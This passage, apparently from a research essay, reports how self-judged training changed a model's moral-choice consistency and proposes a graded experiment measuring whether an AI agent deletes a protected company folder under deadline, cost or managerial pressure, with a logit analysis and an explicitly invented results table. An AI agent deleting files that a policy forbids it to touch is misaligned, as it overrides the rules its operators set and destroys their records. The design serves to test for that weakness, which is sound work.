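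Stability on its own is also a poor goal. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 4 model to write better moral arguments, with the model as its own judge. After training, reversing the options changed its choice in 6.6% of the high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios, down from 14.3%. But it sided with whichever person narrated a personal conflict about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Showing the untrained model four examples lowered that 14.3% to 2.1%, but the model then called 32 of 587 low-ambiguity scenarios impossible to resolve, up from five.

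### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use one task and make the right choice less clear in steps. Suppose that an AI agent has to free up space on a company's shared drive, and one old folder takes up most of it. The agent can delete the folder, leave it alone or ask someone, and code records which it does. Only the company's rules and records change:

| Step | What the agent finds |
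|---|---|
| 1. Explicit prohibition | A policy names the folder and forbids anyone to delete it. |
| 2. General rule | A policy forbids deleting client records, and the folder seems to contain some. |
| 3. Missing fact | A policy allows deleting files that have a backup, but the agent can't tell whether these do. |
| 4. Conflicting instructions | One policy requires deleting all files over five years old, and another requires keeping all client records. The folder holds client records from eight years ago. |

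At every step, the researchers would add the same three stressors: a deadline, a large storage bill and an order from a senior manager. They would word each stressor in the same ten ways at every step and use a neutral sentence of similar length as the control. An unusually forceful wording would affect all four steps, so its effect would largely cancel out when the steps are compared.

Before anyone ran the models, a panel of experts in managing company records would vote on which actions were acceptable in each combination of step and stressor. The researchers would use these votes, rather than their own intentions, to judge how ambiguous each step was. Where the experts disagreed, the researchers would report how often the agent deleted the folder but would not call that a failure rate.

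The analysis would separate the effects of the step and the stressor:

$$\text{logit}(p_{sk}) = a_s + b_k + c_{sk}$$

Here p_sk is how often the agent deletes the folder at step s under stressor k, a_s is the baseline for that step and b_k is the stressor's general effect. The last term, c_sk, is any extra effect the stressor has at that step. The profile carries over if the c terms are all close to zero. An invented example shows what that would look like, with the percentage of runs in which the agent deletes the folder:

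| Step | Neutral sentence | Deadline | Storage bill | Senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prohibition | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Missing fact | 10 | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Conflicting instructions, profile carries over | 50 | 62 | 73 | 82 |
| Conflicting instructions, profile changes | 50 | 82 | 62 | 50 |

In the first three rows, the deadline adds 0.5 logits, the storage bill 1 and the manager's order 1.5. The order raises the rate by only 3 points under the prohibition and by 32 when the instructions conflict, but its effect on the underlying tendency is the same. A developer who had tested only the first step would have correctly identified the order as the most effective stressor but underestimated how often it would matter. In the last row, the deadline is the most effective stressor and the order has no effect, so the same developer would have been wrong about the model's main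 weakness there.

The same analysis could be useful for wording. If the ten wordings differ by about as many logits at step 4 as at step 1, a floor effect is enough to explain why clear-cut tests look steadier. If they differ by more at step 4, models are more sensitive to wording when the right choice is unclear.

The experts' votes matter most for interpreting the effect of the senior manager's order. Under the explicit prohibition, the order is a temptation to break a rule, but when two policies conflict, it might settle which one applies, and deleting the folder could then be right. If the experts' votes shifted as much as the model's choices, the model's shift would show good judgement and shouldn't count as part of a vulnerability profile.

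The design keeps the subject, the tools and the stakes the same, but developers may have trained their models more on explicit prohibitions than on conflicting policies. Drawing conclusions about other domains would also require repeating the test with other tasks, such as approving payments.

The main practical difficulty is the first step, where detecting a shift of one logit from a rate of 1% would take about 1,000 runs per condition, or about 4,000 runs per model across the four conditions. If the model never deleted the folder in any of those runs, the researchers would have no profile to compare with the later steps.
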